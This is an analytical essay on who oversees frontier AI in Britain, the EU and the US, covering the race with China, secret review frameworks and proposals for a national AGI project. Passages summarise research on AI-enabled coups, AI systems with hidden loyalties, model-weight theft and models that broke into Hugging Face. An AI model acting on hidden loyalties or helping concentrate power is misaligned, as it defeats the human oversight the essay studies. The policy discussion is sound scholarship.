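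Onwurah had raised the question of legislation before most of this happened. She asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in a letter dated September 4 (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026) whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. She gave him two weeks to answer and said she intended to publish the reply. In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The government is considering using its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover serious AI incidents and near misses.

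### Who watches the spies' own AI?

In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee oversees the intelligence agencies, including their use of AI. The prime minister nominates its nine members from both houses of Parliament, and Parliament appoints them. The committee can see classified material and question agency heads, but it sends its reports to the prime minister, who can remove passages on security grounds before they reach Parliament. Senior judges approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants, and a special tribunal hears complaints.

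Parliament has openly debated at least one rule affecting intelligence AI. The agencies complained that the safeguards on large sets of personal data made it hard to train machine-learning systems, even on data that was already public. In 2024 Parliament loosened the rules for data in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. It also required ministers to report to the committee every year on how the agencies use the new power. Citizens can read the law and the debate but cannot find out which data the agencies used or whether the resulting systems work.

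The AI Security Institute falls somewhere between two oversight arrangements. Onwurah's committee can question the institute's directors in public but has no routine access to secrets. The Intelligence and Security Committee mainly covers the intelligence agencies, and has complained for years that governments give security work to ordinary departments without extending its remit to match. Joint work between the institute and GCHQ could therefore get less scrutiny than either body's work alone.

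### The exclusion in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and sets conditions for others. Under Article 2(3), it does not apply to systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers a private contractor working for a spy agency as well as the agency itself. It depends on the system's purpose, whereas American exemptions mostly depend on the kind of computer system.

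The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, excluded only military systems. The member states' governments added an exclusion for national security, which the European Parliament's version of June 2023 left out. The governments' wording prevailed in the final negotiations that December. In January 2025 Investigate Europe, a group of journalists, reported from internal records that France had pushed hard for the exclusion. Governments negotiated much of this in private, so citizens who wanted to object to their own minister's position had trouble finding out what it was.

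The governments could cite the EU's founding treaty, which makes national security the "sole responsibility" of each member state. EU product inspectors are also poorly suited to examining a classified targeting system. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, and its allies objected that the exclusion covers anything a government labels national security. For example, the Act restricts police use of live face recognition in public places, but a government could try to avoid the restriction by giving the cameras to its security service. This is easier because the Act does not define national security.

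The word "exclusively" narrows the AI Act's exemption for national security. If a company sells a face-matching program to a security service, which uses it to look for a bomber, the Act does not apply. If the city police then borrow the program to identify people at a demonstration, the Act's introductory notes say that it does apply, and the police must make sure the system complies. If the company sells the program to both from the start, the product has to meet the Act's requirements, although the security service's own use remains exempt. The Act can be enforced against the police only if somebody finds out about the loan, which may not happen if the service keeps its equipment secret.

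Frontier models stay under the Act because developers sell them to everybody, so a company cannot escape its duties by winning an army contract. It must test its most capable models for serious risks, including help with cyberattacks, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin enforcing these duties in August 2026, the month American officials finished a secret framework for much the same danger. European officials must also keep secret what companies tell them in confidence, but the duties are in a published law, and a company can challenge a fine in court.

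### What the courts have held

In October 2020 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the "mere fact" that a measure protects national security does not free a state from EU law. This is the Court's best-known ruling on the question, and it came in a British case. Ministers had ordered telephone companies to give the intelligence agencies everyone's communications data, though not the content of calls. The campaign group Privacy International sued, and the government argued that EU law did not apply. The Court disagreed because an EU directive governed how telephone companies handle data. The orders therefore had to comply with the directive, and blanket handovers did not.

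On the same day, in a French case, the Court ruled that governments facing a serious threat to national security may order companies to keep everyone's data for a limited time, if a court or independent body can review the order. The Court also ruled that when computers search such data for suspects, the search criteria must be reliable and must not discriminate, and a human must check each match before anybody acts against the person. The human check partly answers Deeks's worry about officials who can see only a confidence score, but it helps little if the checker cannot tell why the system chose someone.

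These rulings apply less readily to the AI Act than campaigners might hope. The Court could protect telephone users because the directive covered private companies even when they were acting on a government's orders. The AI Act's national security exclusion covers private suppliers as well as the state. A court could still examine whether national security is really a system's purpose, and whether it is the only one. The Court read a similar exception narrowly in 2024, when it ruled that an Austrian parliamentary inquiry into political interference at a security service was not a national security activity.

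The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted an AI convention in 2024. Britain, the EU and the United States all signed it that September. The convention does not cover national defence, and no country has to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. Those activities are still supposed to respect human rights law and democratic institutions, a condition that the AI Act's exclusion lacks. However, a government that does not apply the convention to its intelligence services also does not have to report on them under the convention.

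Both exclusions leave the older European Convention on Human Rights in place. In 2021 its court found that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy, partly because nobody independent of the government had authorised it. The same court could presumably rule on an intelligence agency's use of AI. But the interception case took almost eight years, and it was brought only because Snowden's leaks had revealed the interception.

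### Britain's institute and its American counterpart

| | AISI in Britain | CAISI in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Trends, comparisons and an account of its own accident; most detailed results stay private | Methods and a few findings on Chinese models; apparently no assessment of an American model since June 2026 |
| Independence | Part of government; its technology chief was also the prime minister's AI adviser until September 2026 | Part of government; the White House removed its head after four days |
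| Legal footing | No statutory powers; relies on voluntary access | No statutory powers; relies on voluntary access |

Neither body has the independence of a court or an auditor. Jade Leung was the British institute's technology chief while advising the prime minister, and the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) shows that she kept a role in both the institute and the government's AI Taskforce afterwards. These close ties probably help the institute get ministers' attention, but they would make it harder for the institute to publish something that embarrassed them. The British government also seeks partnerships with the companies whose AI it tests, and it announced one with Anthropic on the day it renamed the institute.

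Britain put "security" in the name of its testing body, which went on publishing, while the American unit became a centre for "standards and innovation" and later published less. The word "security" therefore does not seem to cause secrecy. The important difference is that Trump's order made the main test classified and gave an intelligence agency the final say over it, while Britain's government brought its security agencies in as partners and left the published findings to a civilian body.

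Still, a comparison of two countries is limited evidence. According to Transformer, the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, so it would probably publish more under any rules. CAISI was more open about American models under Biden, which suggests that the choice of president matters. Most leading developers are American, so a harsh finding about one of them does less political damage to a British minister than it would to an American official.

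The British institute also has less power to account for. It cannot delay a model's release, and because it only gives advice, it can publish its mistakes without inviting a lawsuit. The EU gave real powers to a civilian office, but it had no intelligence agency of its own to give them to instead. The 27 national governments handle the secret parts of European AI policy, and some of them may be as closed as the US government.

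Britain may soon provide a better test. Its cyber bill would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and ministers have discussed stronger rules for AI. If Parliament gives officials power over AI developers, it will have to decide whether the public sees any of the resulting reports or they go only to the National Cyber Security Centre, where freedom-of-information law does not cover them.

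## Does the race with China close off debate about AI rules?

A government can reduce scrutiny without classifying anything. If leaders persuade people that the country must beat a rival or lose its security, people may feel there is nothing left to decide, even when the rules are public. American politicians and AI companies have argued for several years that the United States must beat China to stay secure.

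### The "Regulation Sacrifice"

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the argument that a country should keep AI rules to a minimum until it has won the race. Its supporters believe that security depends on leading in AI and that rules slow developers down. Abiri points out that the argument makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers substantially, and a country that races without rules ends up safer.

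Much of Abiri's evidence comes from the companies' submissions to the 2025 AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", said state AI laws could harm the economy and national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic wanted agencies to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers" to deploying AI quickly.

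Abiri's main worry about democracy is that talk of a race with China turns a choice with several reasonable answers into a question of survival with only one. Suppose a state legislature is considering a bill that would require AI developers to report serious accidents. Legislators would normally ask what the reports would cost and who would read them. But if a company says the bill helps China, anyone who still supports it seems to be taking China's side.

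The submissions show only what companies asked for, and they asked for more than deregulation. Anthropic and OpenAI also wanted federal agencies to get better at assessing powerful models. The argument about racing China did not easily persuade Congress. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, whose supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

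Of the three assumptions, the assumption that a lead will last looks weakest. Abiri cites a comparison in which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. But even a short lead can be useful, which is the premise behind giving defenders early access under the June order. Abiri's case that good rules help innovation relies partly on research into environmental regulation, and findings about car emissions rules may not apply well to rules that delay a model's release.

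Chinese leaders also talk about AI as a contest between great powers. In July 2023 Beijing dropped a plan to license every generative AI service before launch, but it kept security assessments and the requirement to follow "core socialist values". Despite the rivalry, the Chinese government evidently did not give up the controls it cared about most, though Abiri concedes that outsiders must infer its intentions from public statements and rule changes.

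### Who sets the acceptable risk?

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that the race may also change who decides how much danger the public should accept. It focuses on the *risk threshold*, the level of danger above which somebody must act. Its model for setting one is the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr proposed that nuclear power should never expose people to a risk of more than about 100 deaths per million people a year, roughly the risk they already accept in daily life, and that designers should aim far lower.

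Starr thought engineers should calculate such risks and society should decide whether to accept them. He considered it a sign of an autocratic society when technical experts made that decision themselves. Khlaaf and Myers West, both of the AI Now Institute, argue that AI companies and some safety organisations now make it. No legislature has settled how reliable a military AI system must be, so developers set their own standards and cite the race with China as a reason to deploy sooner. This could weaken the armed forces, because an enemy could exploit an unreliable model built into weapons or infrastructure.

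Khlaaf and Myers West write that American safety thresholds came largely from broad democratic deliberation, which overstates how democratic the nuclear age was. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted the industry it regulated, and its overseers in Congress often settled questions in private. Khlaaf and Myers West also do not measure whether any particular threshold fell because of China. Their question about who sets the threshold still applies well to the June 2026 order, which gives officials rather than companies the final say but leaves voters unable to tell how much risk those officials have accepted.

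### The case for treating it as a race

China is a real competitor. An article in Lawfare describes Chinese AI as "first and foremost" a state-led initiative that the government regards as central to economic modernisation and geopolitical competition. If a hostile government were first to build a model that could break into power networks, Americans would suffer the consequences without having had a vote on that government's policies.

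Delaying a model's release also has drawbacks. An early draft of Trump's order gave the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. Ninety days is between two fifths and three quarters of the four-to-seven-month lead in cyber skills that Britain's AI Security Institute measured. The actual loss would be smaller, because the developer could work on its next model during the review, but a hospital that needed a better defensive tool would still have to wait the full three months.

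A president can weigh these drawbacks and choose speed. Voters elect presidents to make such choices and can vote against the president's party if they disagree. Abiri says that questions about regulation have several legitimate answers, and moving fast has to be one of them. When a leader says that the benefits of speed outweigh the risks, people can dispute the size of either, but a leader who says that China has left the country no choice closes off that debate.

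Many Americans share the concern. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June thought it extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI, while 22% thought it not too or not at all important. Twelve percent thought the United States was ahead of China, and 36% thought China was ahead. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that public opinion broadly fits the White House's picture of a race.

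### Does talk of a threat change what people want?

The best-known evidence on this question is about terrorism. In *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, Davis and Silver (2004) analysed a national survey taken shortly after the September 11, 2001 attacks. The more threatened people felt, the less they supported civil liberties. On average, people who were very concerned about another attack chose civil liberties on 53% of the questions, compared with 69% for those who were not very concerned. People who distrusted the government were less willing to give up liberties, however threatened they felt.

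This is a correlation, and frightened people may differ from calm ones in other ways. Most respondents were also unwilling to give up most of their liberties. Michigan State University's *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002) reports the results for all 1,488 people, interviewed by telephone between November 2001 and January 2002. Although 71% wanted to make it a crime to belong to a terrorist organisation, 66% opposed government monitoring of telephone calls and emails. By then, President Bush had authorised the NSA to collect call records in bulk without consulting the public.

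Evidence on China is thinner. *Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations* (bin Oslan, 2025) reports an October 2023 experiment in which 3,281 American adults read a warning about the risk of conflict with China. The source, chosen at random, was a non-partisan, Democratic-leaning or Republican-leaning think tank. Respondents then answered six questions, such as whether the authorities should inspect social media more often for national security. Across the whole sample, changing the source moved the average answer by at most about an eighth of a point on a seven-point scale. The experiment cannot measure the effect of the warning itself, because every respondent read it.

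In a 2018 experiment about AI, GovAI, a research centre then at Oxford, told 2,000 Americans that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read a nationalist article urging the country to stay ahead, and others read one of two articles about the danger of war. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that the nationalist article did little to change opinions. One of the war articles, which quoted Elon Musk, reduced agreement with spending more on military AI by 27%. Everyone had already read about the arms race, so the nationalist article may have added little. GovAI did not ask about regulating companies, and GovAI (2019) describes its results as "more suggestive than conclusive".

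Legislators may react differently from the public. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff (2024) emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators about AI. Some emails told a story, for example about competition with China or about a man whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The stories raised engagement by 30% over an email that only described the organisation behind the study. Messages about competition did no better than messages about ethics. Engagement meant clicking a link or signing up for an online seminar, which doesn't show how a legislator would vote on a bill.

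Two other experiments suggest that framing can have larger effects. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested messages on 2,142 Americans and found that positive ones about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulation. *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* reports that randomly chosen Chinese internet users became more willing to share their data with private companies after researchers reminded them of the technological rivalry with the United States.

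A poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, comes closest to testing the argument about regulation. It asked Americans how quickly they wanted AI to develop, had them consider China taking the lead, and asked again. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%, though two thirds still did not choose that option. The poll had no comparison group, so some people may have changed their answers just because they were asked twice.

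Most people still want rules after hearing the arguments on both sides. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey of 1,202 adults who read briefings and the strongest arguments for and against several proposals. For AI that makes important decisions about people, between 59% and 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, including that caution would hurt innovation, but 79% still wanted such systems to pass a government test before use. Majorities also found the arguments against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons convincing, including that it could give enemies an advantage, but 74% favoured the treaty. The sample came from opt-in online panels, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

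Two polls that asked people to choose between AI rules and beating China found more support for rules. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported a similar ranking, though a campaign for artists whose work AI threatens paid for that poll. People in both China and the United States seem to want rules. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a seven-country survey, support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States.

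Nobody seems to have published the most obvious experiment, which would tell half of a large sample about the race with China and then ask everyone about specific, binding AI rules. There is even less evidence on how members of Congress and senior officials react. Their reactions matter more than the public's if only a few people have to agree to a policy, as with most of the security measures since 2018.

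### A twelve-day delay

On May 21, 2026, Trump was due to sign an order creating a voluntary government review of frontier models, but he called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026).

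A lead is an odd reason to avoid precautions. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people played a game in which they repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Players took more risks when they fell behind and fewer when they were ahead. Presidents may not behave like players in a laboratory game. But if politicians can cite the race as a reason not to regulate whether the country is ahead or behind, no change in its position would make regulation acceptable.

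China may not have been the real reason for the delay. A source told Axios that Trump mainly "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). Trump's adviser David Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had all spoken to him since the previous evening. Musk publicly disputed that he had pressed for the delay, according to PYMNTS. Some people told Nextgov that several technology executives could not attend the ceremony (*White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026). The industry was divided, since Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the review, Fortune (2026) reported.

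Trump signed a nearly identical order on June 2. The main change, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), was to cut the government's maximum early access to a model from 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance who now works at the lobbying firm BGR, thought Sacks had perhaps won the battle over the delay but "lost the war". The objections shortened a voluntary review but left the classified threshold in place.

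The public had little part in this argument. A few executives could reach the president overnight, while most people knew about the draft only from press reports. Such unequal access is common in politics, with or without a security label. But it means Trump's remark about China was the public explanation for a decision he had discussed privately with people who had a commercial interest in it.

### An election about AI

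Debate about AI rules continued in 2026 despite the race with China. Members of Congress introduced rival bills on frontier AI, and a House subcommittee scheduled a hearing on AI and cybersecurity for two days after Trump signed the order. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) called the November midterms the first test of voter sentiment on the AI race.

AI companies and investors funded super PACs, campaign groups that can spend without limit if they act independently of candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans these groups backed lost. Public First, which favours AI rules and so had an interest in saying this, called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Republicans lost many races that year for reasons unrelated to AI.

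Data centres were a more visible issue. According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), anger about them helped Democrats win control of Congress. In exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), over half of voters said data centres were a major factor in their vote. Large majorities opposed having one built in their community. Most Republicans did too, but they still mostly voted for Republican candidates. Voters also sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted.

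A vote against a data centre is weak evidence of what the voter thinks about the race with China, since they may be thinking only of electricity bills and water. The industry can cite the race as a reason to build data centres quickly, but that argument evidently did not persuade most people to accept one nearby. None of these votes was about who should set the threshold for a dangerous model, and people outside the government could hardly have campaigned on that threshold because almost none of them had seen it.

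The two rivals were also talking about AI. Washington announced a dialogue with Beijing in September, and Trump discussed the subject with President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. In the America's New Majority Project poll, 74% of respondents did not trust China's Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI. But people do not necessarily see competition and cooperation as opposites. GovAI found almost no correlation (−0.05) between supporting more military AI and supporting cooperation with China. The talks could weaken the claim that the United States has no choice but to race, though so far voters have had very little to judge.

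### Securitised and contested at the same time

On the Copenhagen School's scale, a securitised issue has left ordinary political debate. In 2026, advanced AI seems to have become both more securitised and more politically debated. Officials classified a threshold and forced two models offline, while voters and legislators argued about AI more than ever.

The June shutdown makes it hard to argue that AI was never securitised. A better reply is that "AI" covers many issues, so the government can treat chips and cyber capabilities as security matters while data centres stay in local politics. This explains much, but not the argument over frontier models, which are the subject of both a secret framework and public bills.

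Securitisation theory treats accepting a threat and accepting the measures a speaker wants as a single act. It fits the evidence better if the two are separated, because an audience can believe a threat is real and still reject the measures. Many respondents to the Program for Public Consultation did roughly this when they found the arguments against regulation convincing but chose regulation anyway. The few officials who made up the enabling audience accepted both the threat and the measures, which was enough for the government to act. Securitisation can therefore put a decision beyond public control without ending public debate about it.

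This also helps to explain when the race argument works. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says that people in Washington can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. But 99 senators voted to remove the ban on state AI laws, even though its supporters had invoked China. The same argument may have helped to delay Trump's order, where only one person had to agree. Preventing government action is also easier than the theory assumes, because a president doesn't need an audience's permission to leave a document unsigned.

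Opponents of secrecy can use the China argument too. In August 2026, five Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand complained that sudden, unexplained restrictions on American models would drive customers to Chinese ones. They asked the administration what its standards and legal authority were, which agencies made the decisions and what recourse companies had (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*). Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that customers choose Chinese models mainly because they are cheap and easy to adapt, though he agreed that unpredictable rules made matters worse. The senators argued for more open government in security terms, an approach Wæver thought could not work, and their letter did not get the framework published.

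The election cannot show how many rules legislators never proposed because they expected someone to bring up China. To find out, researchers would have to ask legislators or their staff which ideas they dropped and why, and nobody seems to have done so systematically.

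## Is security control more or less accountable than company control?

Companies have made most decisions about frontier models, and have made them in private. Their managers choose what to build, which tests to run, how much danger to accept and when to release a model. Critics of security control often compare secret government with open government, but judging whether security agencies reduce accountability requires comparing them with companies as well as with civilian regulators.

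### Why a government might answer to more people

A few chief executives now decide alone whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares their position with that of an American president, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent but, unlike the executives, has to win an election to hold that power.

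Some people on the left want the state to take over for this reason. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) calls control of AI a "sovereignty question" and wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to seize the companies without compensation. He argues that because most people cannot see inside the laboratories, they cannot tell whether the companies are building something deadly or exaggerating to attract investors. He also attacks a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting. By his account, it would let regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Any such law needs a threshold, and Ackerman makes this one sound like permission to kill, but it is reasonable to object when a company helps write the limit that will apply to it.

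Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reaches a similar conclusion from a very different starting point. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that he almost never favours heavy government involvement in industry. He makes an exception for *superintelligence*, meaning AI much more capable than people, because he expects it to be the world's most powerful weapon. He thinks it should not be under "the unilateral command of a random CEO".

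His argument relies on institutional checks, not on the wisdom of officials. The American armed forces have long been strong enough to seize power at home, but elections, courts, laws and officers who would refuse illegal orders have kept them from doing so. These checks have lasted for centuries. By contrast, he writes, the special arrangements that AI companies designed to restrain themselves collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He presumably means November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days.

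A government can also handle facts that are dangerous to publish. Software companies usually repair a known flaw in a web browser quickly, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains that power and water systems can go unrepaired for years or decades. The operator may be unable to switch the system off for repairs, or the firm that wrote the software may have closed. If a model finds a way into such a system and the method is published, attackers can use it long before the operator can fix the flaw.

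Weapons research raises the same problem. Paying a team of mathematicians to pursue one long-shot idea for breaking a code might cost a million dollars. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) estimate that AI agents could produce and test a thousand such ideas for a few hundred dollars. Only one has to work, and a rival state that found it would keep it secret. They conclude that the United States cannot know what others might discover unless it runs the same searches itself, on a very large scale. They work at or with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which would probably get some of the funding for these searches. Still, a company has little reason to spend heavily on looking for weaknesses in American submarines, and nobody would want it to publish the results.

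Theft of model weights is perhaps the best example of a problem that companies cannot solve alone. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its safeguards. Even with good engineers, a company cannot expel a spy or threaten the country that sent one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights.

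Measures like these can protect people abroad too. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that fears biological attack, so it makes its AI developers limit what their models can do in biology or tightens checks on orders for dangerous DNA. Either step makes every other country a little safer. They also point to biological weapons, which states gave up for reasons of national security before they negotiated a treaty banning them. But the benefit depends on what the government fears. If it mainly fears losing a race, it may take more risks with its own models, and a rival might attack its data centres to stop it from winning.

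Together, these arguments make a strong case for giving security agencies some of the work, but they are less convincing on accountability. A government must answer to voters, courts and legislators in a way that a company mostly does not. However, they need information to hold it accountable, and a security agency can withhold much of it. The old and tested checks Aschenbrenner points to developed under a government whose most important actions eventually became known to someone who could object.

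### Proposals for a national project

Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that by 2027 or 2028 the government would be running some kind of project to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that matches people at all intellectual work. He imagined the companies merging more or less voluntarily and working for the Pentagon as Boeing does, with a few hundred researchers in a secure building. He did not expect soldiers to take over the laboratories. By late 2026, officials could influence when some models came out, but competing companies still built them.

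He calls his main claim a prediction and admits that a government project might go badly. In a footnote, he notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the new project's leaders. He also expects Congress to be involved because the project would need trillions of dollars. But he doesn't explain how the checks and balances would work, and complains that hardly anyone has tried to design them.

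*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) proposes oversight modelled on the nuclear chain of command, so that "no single person or group" could use the technology unchecked. This is a strange model to choose, because the US nuclear chain of command ends with one person. Gibbons reports that most Americans are uncomfortable with this. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. A chain of command helps ensure that subordinates obey and shows who gave an order, but it does not make the person at the top explain an order before giving it.

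Hastings-Woodhouse offers a more detailed design but takes no position on whether the project should exist. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the power to stop the project from training a new model. Researchers would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability listed as dangerous. Both staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. A researcher who thought the project was ignoring a danger could raise it anonymously through a representative and would be entitled to a decision, not just an acknowledgement.

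This could catch many mistakes, and the plutonium doctors of the 1940s had nothing like it. But the reports go to the board, chosen officials in the executive branch, and the project's own auditors and risk monitors, so legislators and voters are not guaranteed to hear about a danger. Hastings-Woodhouse adds these safeguards to normal government oversight, so Congress could still ask. Even so, a board of experts deciding in secret how much risk the country should run is close to the guardianship that Dahl criticised.

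Hendrycks and colleagues accept most of the security case but reject a national project. They want governments to see AI "through a national security lens" and to tightly control chips and any model weights that terrorists could use. But they think an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would be a disaster, because China could watch the site by satellite and would probably sabotage it rather than accept American dominance. They would prefer that the great powers deter one another from trying, since each could sabotage the others' projects.

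Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections of one another's data centres. Chinese inspectors might then know more about an American project than American voters do. The inspections could also be carried out by an AI system that reports only whether the project has kept to its limits, they suggest. If that became possible, it's hard to see why the American government could share the result with Beijing but not with its own citizens.

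*The International AGI Project Series* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, explores whether several governments should build AGI together. Forethought calls most of the series work in progress and does not plan to continue it.

### When the state and a few companies join up

Forethought's earlier research note, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), is a good starting point for the opposing case because it includes a serious account of the benefits of a single project. If all Western developers merged, they would have less reason to neglect safety to beat one another. The merged project would probably protect its model weights better, since it would have more money, closer government help and fewer separate systems to defend. Fewer criminals and small states could then get hold of dangerous models.

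Each benefit of merging AI projects into one is uncertain. Companies also compete to look safe, and they have reason to look for faults in each other's products. A regulator could reduce reckless racing without a merger. A single project would be harder to steal from but also a more attractive target, and China might speed up in response. Forethought concludes that it is "very unclear" whether merging would be good or bad, but its best guess is "probably net bad" because merging would concentrate power.

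Competing companies check one another whether or not they want to. They have experts who can recognise a rival's misconduct, and they must sell good products widely to survive. A single project could adopt rules to imitate these checks, such as letting many firms sell services based on its models. But its leaders could drop the rules later, and would be most tempted to do so once the project became very powerful. The president can also monitor one project much more closely than five, which makes a single project less independent of the government.

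People who seize power have always needed help from many others, such as soldiers, police and civil servants, any of whom can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could do much of this work instead. The paper warns of three dangers: AI systems built to be loyal to one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and a small group keeping the strongest systems to itself. That group could come from a company, the armed forces or a president's office.

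Aschenbrenner warns that a chief executive could overthrow the government without the help of the company's staff, because AI would have replaced most of them. If AI can do that, it can presumably also replace the military officers who might resist a president. This is a serious problem for his argument, because it would greatly weaken one of the checks he trusts most, generals who refuse illegal orders. A national project would remove the danger of a coup by a company but increase the danger of one by the people in charge of the project.

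Nobody has carried out such a coup, and there is no good way to estimate how likely one is. The argument is also weaker against a security agency that reviews several companies' models than against one that runs the only project, though it still applies in part. Unhappy customers can usually leave a company and unhappy voters can turn against a government, but both may find it hard to know whom to blame when officials and a few large developers settle matters privately, as they did over the limits on GPT-5.6. A developer that depends on officials' goodwill to release its products also has a reason to please them first.

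Rivalry between companies still helps accountability. Amazon, a competitor, found the weakness in Fable before the June shutdown, and a merged project would have had no such competitor. But Amazon took the finding to the White House, so the public could not judge how serious the weakness was.

### Guarding weights and hiding procedures

One can ask which measures the danger from AI justifies, rather than whether AI "is" a security matter. Rita Floyd, of the University of Birmingham, has adapted just war theory to develop criteria for this. As she explains in *Symposium introduction*, securitisation in her sense involves measures that most reasonable people would normally find unacceptable. Such measures can be right if they pass certain tests, with separate ones for starting them, carrying them out and ending them.

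The US government could cite AI-enabled cyberattacks to defend two measures. The first requires developers to protect the weights of their most capable models, with government help, by using secure buildings and background checks on staff. The second is the government's refusal to publish its seven-page framework for reviewing models before release and its criteria for choosing trusted partners. This refusal is separate from the classification of the test itself.

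Floyd requires an objective danger, likely enough to matter, to the survival or essential character of something worth protecting. Officials' sincere belief in a danger is not enough. A model that could disable power networks or help someone make a pandemic virus might qualify, while one that finds minor flaws in websites would not. Floyd also requires that the country under threat meets its people's basic needs and respects those of outsiders. Both measures are justified by the same danger to the same country, so either both pass or both fail. This comparison assumes that the models are dangerous enough and that both measures pass.

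**Right intention** requires officials to be trying to protect what they say they are protecting. Floyd (2019), in *Just Initiation of Securitization*, calls this sincerity of intention. Keeping model weights from thieves plainly serves the stated purpose, even if it also suits the companies. The motives for hiding the framework are less clear. Officials may have been sincere about all the reasons they gave, but two of them, legal privilege and business confidentiality, have nothing to do with cyberattacks.

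**Proportionate measures.** A measure's expected good must exceed its expected harm. Floyd counts only the good of removing the threat, so convenience for officials and the privacy of a company's customer list don't count in favour of secrecy. Better locks and monitored networks do little harm compared with the theft they might prevent. Some measures Aschenbrenner expects, such as constant surveillance of researchers and limits on their freedom to leave, would be harder to justify. A ban on foreign staff could be self-defeating because, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, a large share of the top researchers are Chinese nationals. Hiding the framework harms small developers and Congress, as its critics pointed out, and keeps very little from an attacker.

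The measure must be more likely to remove the threat than less harmful alternatives are. Government help with guarding model weights passes this test if RAND is right that companies cannot keep determined states out by themselves. That would not justify the government running the laboratories, because it could help several companies at once or set strict standards for all of them. Hiding the framework fails the test, because officials could redact the few sensitive details and publish the rest.

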